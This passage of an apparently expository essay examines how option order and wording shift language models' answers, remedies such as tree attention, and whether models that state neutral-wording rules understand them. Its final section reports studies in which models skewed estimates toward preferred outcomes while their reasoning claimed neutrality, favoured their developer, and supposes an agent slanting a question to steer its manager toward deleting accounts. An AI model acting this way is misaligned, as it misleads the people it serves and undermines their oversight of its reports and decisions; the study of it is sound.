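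To compare the remedies fairly, they then trained their own small decision model on about 891,000 examples, with the right answers spread evenly over all positions. The table averages results over seven sets of questions. Its last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order tested.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Fall across orders |
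|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Subtract the average preference for each position | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Rescale the scores for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Train twice on the data, with a new order each time | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Average over two random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Shortlist options one by one, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 |
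| Process each option separately from the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

The eighth remedy, averaging over rotations of the whole list, is missing because it was too expensive to test on two of the seven sets.

Neither correction for position helped. Subtracting the average preference would remove most of the effect if being listed first gave every option the same advantage in every question. But Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect varies mainly from question to question, which agrees with the finding that shuffling unlikely options can change the answer. The correction even made the results worse, probably because the researchers had to estimate the preferences from few examples on the smaller sets.

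Training is only part of the cause. The training scripts for Laya, one of the least steady decision models in the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, list the options in the question's order unless the developer chooses to shuffle them. *Maya a1* points out that, according to the scripts' documentation, a model can learn a position preference this way. When Liu and colleagues trained their model four times on the same data in the same order, the fall across orders was 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 when they changed the order each time. But the basic model fell 10.4 points even though right answers were evenly spread in its training data, so balanced data doesn't prevent order effects.

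A model that sees only one version of a question can't compare its answers across versions. A user can make that comparison by asking the question with the options in several orders and averaging the probabilities. According to *GYROval*, varying the order is the only workable remedy for people who use a company's model over the internet and get back only text, because they can't alter the model or see its probabilities but can count its answers. *GYROval* also cites a study by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. Brucks and Toubia removed the bias only by combining answers from all 32 versions of the prompt.

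Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since three options have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. A common shortcut is to rotate the list, moving the first option to the end each time, until every option has been in every place. But rotation preserves most of the sequence. Rotating A, B, C gives ABC, BCA and CAB, while rotating C, B, A gives the other three orders, CBA, BAC and ACB. Averaging a model's answers over the first set can therefore favour a different option than averaging over the second.

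In *Consider, Then Choose*, averaging over rotations halved the share of answers that changed when the options were shuffled, from 18.6% to 9.3%, for two open models over five sets of questions. The paper's own remedy, the shortlisting method in the table, removed the remaining changes. It scores each option alone, keeps the few best, and ranks them by score before rotating them. The ranking doesn't depend on the original order, so every order leads to the same comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method took 14 to 32 times as much processing as a single answer.

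A researcher who needs only overall results can use a method that takes less computation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers then reversed the scale for half of the samples, as pollsters do with people. This balances the overall results but doesn't make any single answer more stable. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the overall rate of "unknown" answers under one fixed order differed by only 0.21 points from the average over three orders. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on the order of the options.

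### Preventing options from influencing one another

Tree attention changes the model itself. In an ordinary model, a mechanism called attention passes information to each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If the options are listed as tea, coffee and water, the numbers that represent coffee inside the model include information from tea, which they wouldn't if coffee came first. The model also encodes each token's position in the text, so these numbers reflect how far down the list the option is.

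Tree attention removes both influences. The tokens for coffee can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to tea or water. The model also treats every option as if it came immediately after the question. The representation of coffee therefore depends only on the question and the option itself, so it is identical in all six orders of the list.

The model still has to choose between the options. A final "read-out" token takes in information from the question and all the options, and each option's score depends on how well its representation matches that of the read-out. In simplified form, the probability of option *a* is

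$$p(a)=\frac{e^{s(r,\,h_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s(r,\,h_{a'})}}$$

where *h* is the representation of an option, *r* is the read-out and *s* measures the match between them. Attention combines its inputs as a weighted sum, and a sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. Neither *r* nor any *h* therefore changes when someone reorders the list, and so the probabilities can't change either. This holds by construction, whatever the model learned about positions in training.

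Adding tree attention after training lowered the model's average accuracy by 1.1 points, because the model had learned to process options that could influence one another. When Liu and colleagues trained with tree attention from the start, accuracy matched the ordinary model's, but each training step took about 20% longer. A larger, 4-billion-parameter version also had no order effects and was more accurate on average than two of the three existing models of similar size that they could test on all seven sets.

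Processing each option without the question or the other options also guarantees the same answer in any order, but it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The model did especially badly on negated questions, such as "Which of these is NOT…?", scoring 44.4% against the ordinary model's 68.0%. An option's representation can't reflect the word "not" if the model forms it without the question. Tree attention avoids this by letting every option attend to the question.

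Tree attention doesn't reduce the effect of wording, because every option's representation still depends on the question. Naming a president in the question, or calling a policy "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor", affects all of these representations. Developers can block the influence of option order because order is usually irrelevant to the answer, but the model can't answer without the question's words.

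Tree attention also requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a hosted model can't add it themselves. Models that use other kinds of attention would need their own version of it.

### Wording that carries information

The results give little support to the idea that models treat option order as information. CogBias told the models that the order was random, which removed any reason to take it as a hint, but their choices between two answers depended on position about as much as before. *Stance Drift* repeated its survey with the answer scale reversed, and one of its summary measures moved only from 0.570 to 0.584, so any hint in the unusual order made little difference to that measure.

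The case is stronger for wording. In ordinary life, an answer that cites a university study is somewhat more likely to be right than one with no source, so a judge that gives it extra weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, at least until it has reason to think the citation is false. This could explain why Yin and colleagues' models initially favoured the wrong answers, but not the cases in which Opus called a citation fabricated and still stood by its choice.

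Models may also use wording to guess what kind of answer the user wants. In another of Hills's examples, ChatGPT was asked to assign each word in a list to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara the words about home and family and John the words about work. When asked whether it could be wrong, it said that the request had included no criteria and that it had followed traditional stereotypes. That may be how ChatGPT interpreted the task, but its explanation is weak evidence of the cause because models can produce plausible explanations after the fact.

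If models rely on wording when they have little other information, giving them more should make them less sensitive to wording. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts often made models more resistant to cognitive biases. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study of risky choices, the effect of gain and loss wording also shrank for five of the six models when they could read cards with further details. Both results fit the prediction, but details can also change which option is best, as the cards did, and a longer prompt may lead a model to process the question more thoroughly. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text would help separate these explanations.

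Spelling mistakes shifted the answers of every model that Tjuatja and colleagues tested. These shifts are harder to explain as a response to information in the question. At least in those older models, some of the shift was simply instability.

### What the remedies can and can't settle

The evidence suggests that option order shifts models' answers mainly because of how they process lists. Order mattered most when the model was unsure between a few options, and the effect depends on how the options interact as well as on their positions. Reminders had small or inconsistent effects, partly because models have no second version of the question to compare.

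The success of tree attention is limited evidence about what causes order effects, because any method that hides the order from a model will eliminate them, whether they came from its training data, its architecture or a reasonable inference from the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) similarly points out that adjusting a model's output scores can reduce the effect without identifying the mechanism inside the model. The more informative result is that accuracy didn't fall when Liu and colleagues trained with tree attention, so their model evidently didn't need the influence of one option on another to answer these questions well.

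Attempts to find the cause inside models are still inconclusive. Huang and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that differed between prompts encouraging a bias and prompts discouraging it. Subtracting these patterns while a model answered reduced its biased answers by 26–32%. However, subtracting random patterns also reduced biased answers, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. Patterns learned from one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. The intervention may therefore have disturbed the models' answers generally instead of removing the cause of a particular bias.

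The cause is less clear for wording. Warnings had their largest effect on false authority, and Hills's prompt led ChatGPT to question a false premise. These results suggest that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but neither experiment measured shifts between two wordings of a survey question. The reasoning models that Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found insensitive to framing may have been steadier because they used this knowledge without being prompted or because they were trained differently.

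A test on survey questions could separate the explanations by giving the same model different kinds of help. Some runs would warn it about loaded words, some would tell it that a computer had chosen the wording at random, and some would show it both wordings before asking for one answer. If the warning alone removed the shift, the model probably hadn't been using the rule. If being told that the wording was random removed it, the model had probably been treating the wording as information. If only seeing both wordings removed it, the more likely obstacle would be the lack of a comparison. The warning would also need testing on questions where the authority or the added detail is relevant, because a model that ignored all such content would give steady answers but miss things that should change them.

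## Does the gap show that a model does not understand neutral question design?

Suppose a model correctly explains why pollsters vary the order of answer options, and its own answer to a survey question then changes when someone reverses the list. It's natural to conclude that the model has memorised an explanation it doesn't understand. As an argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Anyone who understands a rule of neutral question design can use the rule as well as state it.
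2. Keeping one's own answer steady when a question breaks the rule is a way of using it.
3. Some models state the rule correctly but change their answers when a question breaks it.
4. Those models therefore don't understand the rule.

Separate studies of what models can explain and how their answers shift provide good but indirect evidence that some models can state the rules of neutral question wording yet change their own answers with wording and option order. The harder questions are what understanding these rules requires and whether answering consistently counts as using them.

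### What a correct definition shows

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in a person but not in a model. They treat a concept as a set of rules that separates valid instances from invalid ones. Let *X* be all the text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each item in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**.

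Nobody can check a person's judgment of every possible haiku, so teachers rely on short tests. These tests work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write faulty haikus. A correct definition rules out that mistake and the others people tend to make.

Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions with this property a keystone. If *F<sub>h</sub>* is the set of interpretations that people can have, a keystone *S* is a minimal set of items for which

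$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

The implication holds only for interpretations in *F<sub>h</sub>*. A model could have an interpretation that no person has, and with it answer every keystone item correctly but many other items incorrectly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Grigory Potemkin's fake villages. A test made for people is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

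The same reasoning applies to survey rules. A person who wrongly thinks pollsters vary the order of the options to keep respondents from getting bored will give that reason when asked. Someone who gives the right reason could probably also spot the fault in a survey plan that keeps the order fixed. A model may have learned the right reason from textbooks, so giving it may not show that the model could spot the fault.

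Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, fail in this way. They used 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model gave a correct definition, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that required using the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. For classification tasks, where guessing would get half the answers right, they doubled this share so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

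| Task | Potemkin rate | Range across models | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The models classified almost three-quarters of the examples correctly, so the rate for classification makes their performance sound worse than it was. But they often failed at writing and editing, sometimes in strange ways. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

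People may make some of these mistakes too. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that no person would, but they report no scores for people who had defined the same concepts. A person who could explain a rhyme scheme would rarely make GPT-4o's mistake. But a student who could define Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, might easily slip on the game theory task of constructing a payoff table with an exact number of them. For the psychological biases, the right answers to the classification questions were the majority verdicts of three psychologists on Reddit posts, and informed people could disagree with some of them.

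Asking for a definition might also be too easy a test, even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter test that required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. These results show that potemkin understanding can occur, but they come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and don't establish how common it is in current models.

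The three tasks also show what Mancoridis and colleagues mean by using a concept. For the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already put into it), the models had to judge whether a Reddit user had committed it, write an example of it, and add a line to a post to introduce or remove it. The researchers didn't test whether the models commit the fallacy themselves. For question design, the equivalent tasks would be diagnosing faulty questions, writing sound ones and repairing drafts. The experiment therefore supports the premise that understanding a rule includes being able to use it, but not the premise that keeping one's answer steady across changes in wording and option order is a way of using the rule.

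### Whether resisting is a use of the rule

Rules of question design are for question writers, and they are based on how other people answer. Pollsters vary the order of the options because respondents favour some positions in a list. This rule doesn't help a respondent decide which option to choose. A model whose answer changes with the order is behaving as pollsters expect respondents to behave. It can understand the rule and still be affected by the order, just as a doctor who understands hay fever can still have it.

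The formal definition of a potemkin, a case where *f*(*x*) differs from *f\**(*x*), leads to the same conclusion. For the concept of a neutral question, *X* contains definitions, survey questions and survey plans, and an interpretation judges whether each is correct or neutral. The answer "rather important" to a question about family is not a judgment of whether the question is neutral, so a shift from "rather important" to "very important" can't be a potemkin.

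Writing a fair question and answering an unfair one are different skills, so a model that answers unsteadily may still know how to write fair questions, which is what pollsters need. This answers a possible defense of the original argument, based on the distinction philosophers draw between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. According to that defense, the model knows *that* option order affects answers but doesn't know *how* to deal with it.

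A better objection is that anyone who recognises a loaded word or a false premise should be able to discount it. This has some force when the fault is visible in the question. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a citation was invented but still upheld the judgment in favour of the answer containing it. That is a serious failure of judgment, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the concept of false authority, because it had correctly identified the citation as invented.

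A shift caused by option order is weaker evidence of a failure to apply knowledge than a shift caused by wording, because the model has no access to the answer it would have given with the options reversed.

### Experts who know about an effect and still show it

Mancoridis and colleagues define a potemkin partly by comparison with people. Research on philosophers suggests that people can explain an effect and still show it, so a model that does both may be failing in the same way people do.

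The experiments use trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. Many people think pushing is worse. Philosophers often explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, under which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

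Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied which scenario came first. The order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, the difference among philosophers on the double-effect cases was 19 percentage points (54% against 73%). Among those with a PhD in ethics it was 25 points (50% against 75%), although chance could easily explain why it was larger.

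The philosophers might not have recognised the problem, or might have answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the push case or a "drop" case, in which pulling a lever drops the victim into the vehicle's path. The two cases appeared in random order, and participants rated each on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

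Half of the participants received an instruction to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the scenario and "different ways of describing the case". They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

Across all participants, 24% gave the push and switch cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 45% did when it came second. For the drop and switch cases, the figures were 46% and 70%. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced the order effect.

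The participants then answered questions with gain or loss wording, modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's outbreak problem. On the first such problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% chose it when the options mentioned people saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but not significantly so.

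These results are relevant to models because many of the philosophers already knew about the effect. In the questionnaire, 62% reported familiarity with framing effects and loss aversion, and 13% claimed expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that familiarity or expertise reduced the effect. Their tests among philosophers were less sensitive than their comparison of philosophers with other people, and the participants assessed their own expertise. Nobody asked the philosophers to explain a framing effect, but most who claimed expertise could presumably have done so.

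The philosophers may have had good reasons to answer the two wordings differently, for example if they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same gap on the second problem a participant sees. Instead, the second answers moved towards those given to the opposite wording, apparently because participants' first answers influenced their second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation is possible.

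Order may affect which general principles philosophers accept, but the evidence is weaker. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the scenarios in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the larger experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Order may therefore affect a well-informed person's statement of a principle less than their judgment of a case.

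Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers. The significance of these effects for ethics is still disputed, and Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against sceptics who cite the effects. But even if the effects show that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, they don't show that philosophers fail to understand trolley problems or framing effects.

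Evidence from other experts is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more likely than students to show framing effects. In *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2009) found that the wording of an email affected when junior economists registered for a conference, but not when senior ones did. Half of the people who had submitted papers received an email that described a $50 difference in the fee as a penalty for registering late. For the other half, the email described it as a discount for registering early.

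Long experience with framing may have protected the senior economists, but they could have differed in other ways. For example, someone whose university pays the fee has little reason to react to either word. The most direct test of whether knowledge protects people would be to give survey methodologists, who study these effects professionally, a split-ballot experiment without telling them its purpose.

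The evidence from philosophers suggests that people commonly show an effect even when they can explain it, so a model that does the same isn't showing potemkin understanding. But this comparison doesn't cover every shift in a model's answers. In the earlier research that Tjuatja and colleagues relied on, spelling mistakes didn't change people's answers, but they affected every model the team tested. This failure, which people don't share, casts doubt on how well the models process questions, not on whether they understand the rules for writing them.

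### Steady answers without any knowledge of the rule

A model can also give steady answers without understanding survey design. Tree attention stops the options in a list from influencing one another, so reordering them can't change the probabilities the model assigns them. This would be true even if the model's training data had never mentioned surveys. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with tree attention only picks from a list, so it can't explain in writing why order matters.

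Ordinary software can achieve the same result. A short program could sort the options alphabetically and relabel them, so that a model receives the same list whatever the original order. The model's flip rate would then be zero apart from random variation, even though the program doesn't understand primacy and wouldn't teach the model anything about it.

The understanding may belong to the engineers who designed the system, but that doesn't show whether the model can apply the rule elsewhere. If a user asked the model to draft a questionnaire, sorting the answer options it receives would not affect whether it included an instruction to rotate the options in the draft. Steady answers to reordered questions are therefore no evidence of whether the model can apply the rule in its own drafts.

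Wording differs from option order because a model can't ignore the words of a question and still answer it. To resist biased wording, the model would have to keep its answer when a president's name is added to a question about sending troops, but be willing to change it when the question adds that thousands of soldiers may die. Treating these additions differently is close to distinguishing biased wording from a change of meaning, so doing it consistently would be some evidence that the model can apply the rule.

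That evidence would still be limited. A model that strongly opposed sending troops might give the same answer whatever was added to the question, and a model trained on many similar pairs could have learned which additions to ignore without being able to recognise a new kind of bias. A tester would need to choose topics on which the model is undecided and wording faults that are unlikely to be in its training data.

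### Explaining and doing as separate mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why a language model might be able to explain a task well but not do it well. A model's outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, which they call polyphony. They therefore argue that it is unsafe to assume a model's abilities have a single source. That assumption makes sense for people, because someone who can explain a task well can usually also do it and find mistakes in it.

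Their analogy compares a model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel corresponds to a layer of the model and works from the notes that earlier panels left. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody sees the whole case or is in charge, but the jury has to deliver one verdict, which corresponds to the next word the model produces.

A model's explanation of why option order matters could be unconnected to whatever produces its survey answers or draft questions. Researchers found a similar disconnect when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated that the answer was around 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, a valid method but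 not the one it had used.

A sound mechanism can also exist without controlling what the model does. Queloz and Beckmann describe several ways this can happen:

- **It stays idle.** A model may have the means to judge whether a question is leading but not use them when a user asks for a question about troop numbers.
- **The model misapplies it.** A small model trained on Manhattan taxi routes sometimes made impossible moves, although researchers recovered an accurate street map from its internal activity. It had trouble keeping track of its position on unfamiliar kinds of route. In survey design, a model might know that pollsters vary the options but shuffle a scale from "excellent" to "poor", which they should only reverse.
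- **Other mechanisms outvote it.** Some models have a mechanism that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms override it when the argument's content is implausible. The same could have happened when Opus identified an invented citation and still upheld its verdict, although nobody has traced the cause.
- **There isn't enough computation.** A model that has to answer immediately may be unable to use what it has learned. This may be why reasoning models were less sensitive to framing.

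The output alone isn't enough to tell whether a model lacks a suitable mechanism, has one that is inactive, or has one that other mechanisms override. A model that lacks the mechanism needs further training, but in the other two cases better instructions or a small adjustment may be enough. In one experiment on matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

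Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the relevant mechanisms are. Hold is how reliably the model applies them correctly and how reliably they determine its output.

Two models might write equally many leading questions in their first drafts for different reasons. One might recognise only obvious phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree" but always remove them. The other could find subtle assumptions in a question but often fail to check for them while drafting. The second model has a deeper understanding of neutral wording but applies it less reliably. Asking each model to review its own drafts would help to tell them apart, because only the second would find the subtle faults.

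Queloz and Beckmann apply this idea to GPT-4o's failed rhyme. They object to calling its understanding an illusion, because the model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the error. They think a sound mechanism for writing rhymes may have been missing, unused, misapplied or overridden, and that the model's behaviour can't show which.

One problem with their view is that if any failure might conceal an unused mechanism, someone could always claim that a model understands a rule it never follows. The idea of hold limits such claims, because a mechanism that never affects a model's drafts gives the model no understanding of how to draft. The two papers disagree less here than they seem to, since both imply that a user shouldn't trust a model to apply a rule just because the model can state it. They differ over whether a model that states a rule and recognises breaches of it, but breaks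 it when writing, partly understands the rule or only appears to.

The evidence about mechanisms comes mostly from small or older models performing tasks such as arithmetic and logic, and none of it covers the rules of survey design. Queloz and Beckmann argue that larger models should be able to form sound mechanisms too, but accept that these models may not always use them.

Their definition also helps explain what a shift in a model's own answers shows. On their account, a model understands what it is doing if its output comes from sound mechanisms for the task. When a model answers a question about family, the task is to weigh the options by their content. If reversing the list of options changes its answer, the answer depends partly on position. This is some evidence that the model doesn't firmly hold whatever views it has about family, but not that it fails to understand survey design,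 because answering the question doesn't require that understanding.

### Which abilities count as evidence

Someone who still thinks that models don't understand neutral question design can drop the claim about resisting. They can argue instead that understanding a design rule includes being able to spot breaches and write questions that follow it, and that some models that state the rules often fail at both. The examples of the philosophers and tree attention don't count against this version, because the rules are meant for spotting faults and writing questions. This version also matches the tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues used.

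The evidence for the revised argument is mixed. While following instructions to look for double-barrelled statements, GPT-4o wrote new ones, clearly failing to apply a rule. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found about two-thirds of the problems that a human coder found in published questions. These results suggest that older models partly understand neutral question design.

People who know the rules also often write faulty questions, as Pew Research Center's warning about the difficulty of the job suggests. A single faulty draft is therefore weak evidence against understanding. A stronger test is whether the model recognises the fault when it sees the draft again. Mancoridis and colleagues used a test of this kind, asking models to write an example that did or didn't fit a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether it fitted. They doubled the share of disagreements so that guessing would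 score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so about 32% of its judgments contradicted what it had set out to write. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03.

A low score doesn't guarantee understanding, because a model can make the same mistake when writing and when judging. A version of the test for survey design would therefore need human coders to decide whether each question was neutral. If the model wrote a leading question and later identified the fault, the problem would be that it failed to apply a rule it knew. If it approved the question, that would suggest its understanding was shallow.

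The table gives a rough weighting for all four abilities.

| Ability | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | Weak evidence of understanding | Moderate evidence against |
| Diagnosing | Strong evidence, if the faults are unfamiliar and the test includes sound questions | Strong evidence against |
| Writing | Moderate evidence | Moderate evidence against, or strong if the model also approves the faulty question |
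| Resisting changes in order | No evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Resisting changes in wording | Weak evidence, if the model still responds to changes in meaning | Weak evidence against, mainly if the model had identified the fault |

Failing to state a rule is only moderate evidence that a model doesn't understand neutral question design, because a good editor may write balanced questions by instinct and struggle to explain how. Writing neutral questions successfully is also moderate evidence of understanding, because a model can copy standard formats, such as "Do you favor or oppose…?", without recognising when a topic needs something else.

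Diagnosing deserves the most weight because it requires applying the rule to a particular question, and a tester can vary the question to rule out shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small model that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, partly by using the names of actors. Replacing an actor's name often reversed the classification. A model could similarly learn to flag any survey question that names a president. The test should therefore include well-worded questions that mention a president, such as whether respondents approve of the president's work, and leading questions that contain none of the usual leading phrases.

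Correctly predicting how a rewording will change people's answers would also be better evidence of understanding than giving steady answers. If a model correctly predicted that the word "welfare" would lower people's support for a policy, it would have shown that it understands the effect, even if its own support also fell.

A model that can state a rule of neutral wording but is swayed by questions that break it may therefore still understand neutral question design. If it could state the rule but not recognize when a question breaks it, that would show a lack of understanding, at least of that rule. By this standard, GPT-4o's double-barrelled revisions are stronger evidence against its understanding than the 41-point effect of gain and loss wording on its risky choices.

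## Can a model with this gap be trusted to frame questions for its principals?

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's customer database. It finds 600 accounts that nobody has used for years and thinks they should be deleted, but it has to ask a manager first. The agent can explain the rules of neutral wording, yet its own answers change when someone reorders the options. Whether that should worry the manager depends on which tasks the agent does.

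A model's sensitivity to wording and option order matters least when it writes a question that someone then tests on people, because writing a fair question and answering one consistently are different skills. Anyone can compare the wording with the rules or try two versions with respondents.

### Jobs that depend on the model's own answers

The agent also has to interpret the reply. If the manager writes "Fine, as long as finance doesn't need them", the agent must decide whether this is an approval, a refusal or an instruction to ask finance first. That is a choice from a list, so an order effect like the one Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-6 Luna Decisions could lead the agent to treat a conditional reply as an approval. A simple precaution is to classify the reply twice, with the options in opposite orders, and ask the manager to clarify if the results differ.

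Multiple-choice questions leave less to interpret. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that switching an agent's questions from free text to fixed options reduced misunderstandings. But the manager then chooses from a list, so the order of the options can affect the manager instead of the model.

An agent often guesses what its principal would want instead of asking, and acts on the guess, so a shift in its answer changes what it does. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to models in five equivalent formats. Changing the format changed how often a model chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Varying the order of the four options and combining the answers brought the models' choices closer to those of human annotators,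 although Gemini 3.6 Flash barely improved.

*The Default Trap* (2026) found even larger shifts in agents that choose from a list of accounts. Without a stated priority, reversing the list made the agents 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to pick their usual option. In a retail task, one model went from picking its usual option 96.7% of the time to never picking it. When the researchers stated a priority, it almost completely determined the choice in either order. According to *Consider, Then Choose*, order matters most when options are nearly tied. An agent with no reason to prefer one account faces such a near-tie, and a stated priority breaks it. Principals who expect an agent to act alone should therefore tell it their priorities, whichever model it runs on.

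The agent might also test a draft on itself by answering two versions and treating matching answers as a sign that the wording is neutral. A steadier model isn't necessarily better for this job, because a model with tree attention will never detect an order effect, however strongly order affects people. Models also have a mixed record of predicting human reactions, so matching answers don't justify skipping a test on people.

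### Knowing the rules makes steering easier

The rules for writing neutral questions also describe how to bias them. A writer who knows that readers favour early options can list their preferred answer first. The agent in the example could ask "Shall I clear out the 600 obsolete accounts?" or "Should I delete or keep 600 customer accounts that have been inactive for three years?" The first version calls the accounts obsolete, but the manager is supposed to decide whether they are. A model might write that version on purpose, or by accident if it can't recognise a loaded word.

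A model's ability to state the rules of neutral wording, diagnose slanted questions and write neutral ones doesn't show what it will do when it prefers one answer. Resistance to wording and option order isn't evidence of good intent either, because a model whose own answers never shift could still write slanted questions for other people.

This gap matters more because models can have preferences about the answers, and *Value Leakage* shows that these preferences can influence what they tell users. In one test, researchers asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a donation to a bad one. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1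 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58%.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reliably reveal the bias. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet and giving an honest figure, while revising that figure until it reached the side that led to the good donation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model often wrote openly that they were aiming for that donation. The researchers mostly read summaries of the reasoning, but acknowledgments of the influence were even rarer in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries.

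In a more realistic test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results, because they designed most of the tests while trying them on Claude, and because a model may look unbiased only because it has no preference about the outcome.

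None of these tests asked a model to write a question for its principal, but they show that a model's preferences can affect its output without the model disclosing this. A slanted question could also be hard to catch, because the principal usually sees only one wording.

### Whether models' wording changes people's decisions

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how model-written text affects medical decisions. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, each received about six questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer, for a total of 939 decisions.

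Averaged over the eight models, participants changed 27.58% of their answers. They went from wrong to right in about 17% of cases and from right to wrong in 2.81%. In the remaining changes, they swapped one wrong answer for another.

| Model that wrote the analysis | Answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.8% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
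| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained on examples | 30.9% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, also trained on preferences | 19.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

There were only about 117 decisions per model on average, so most figures in the last column represent a handful of cases.

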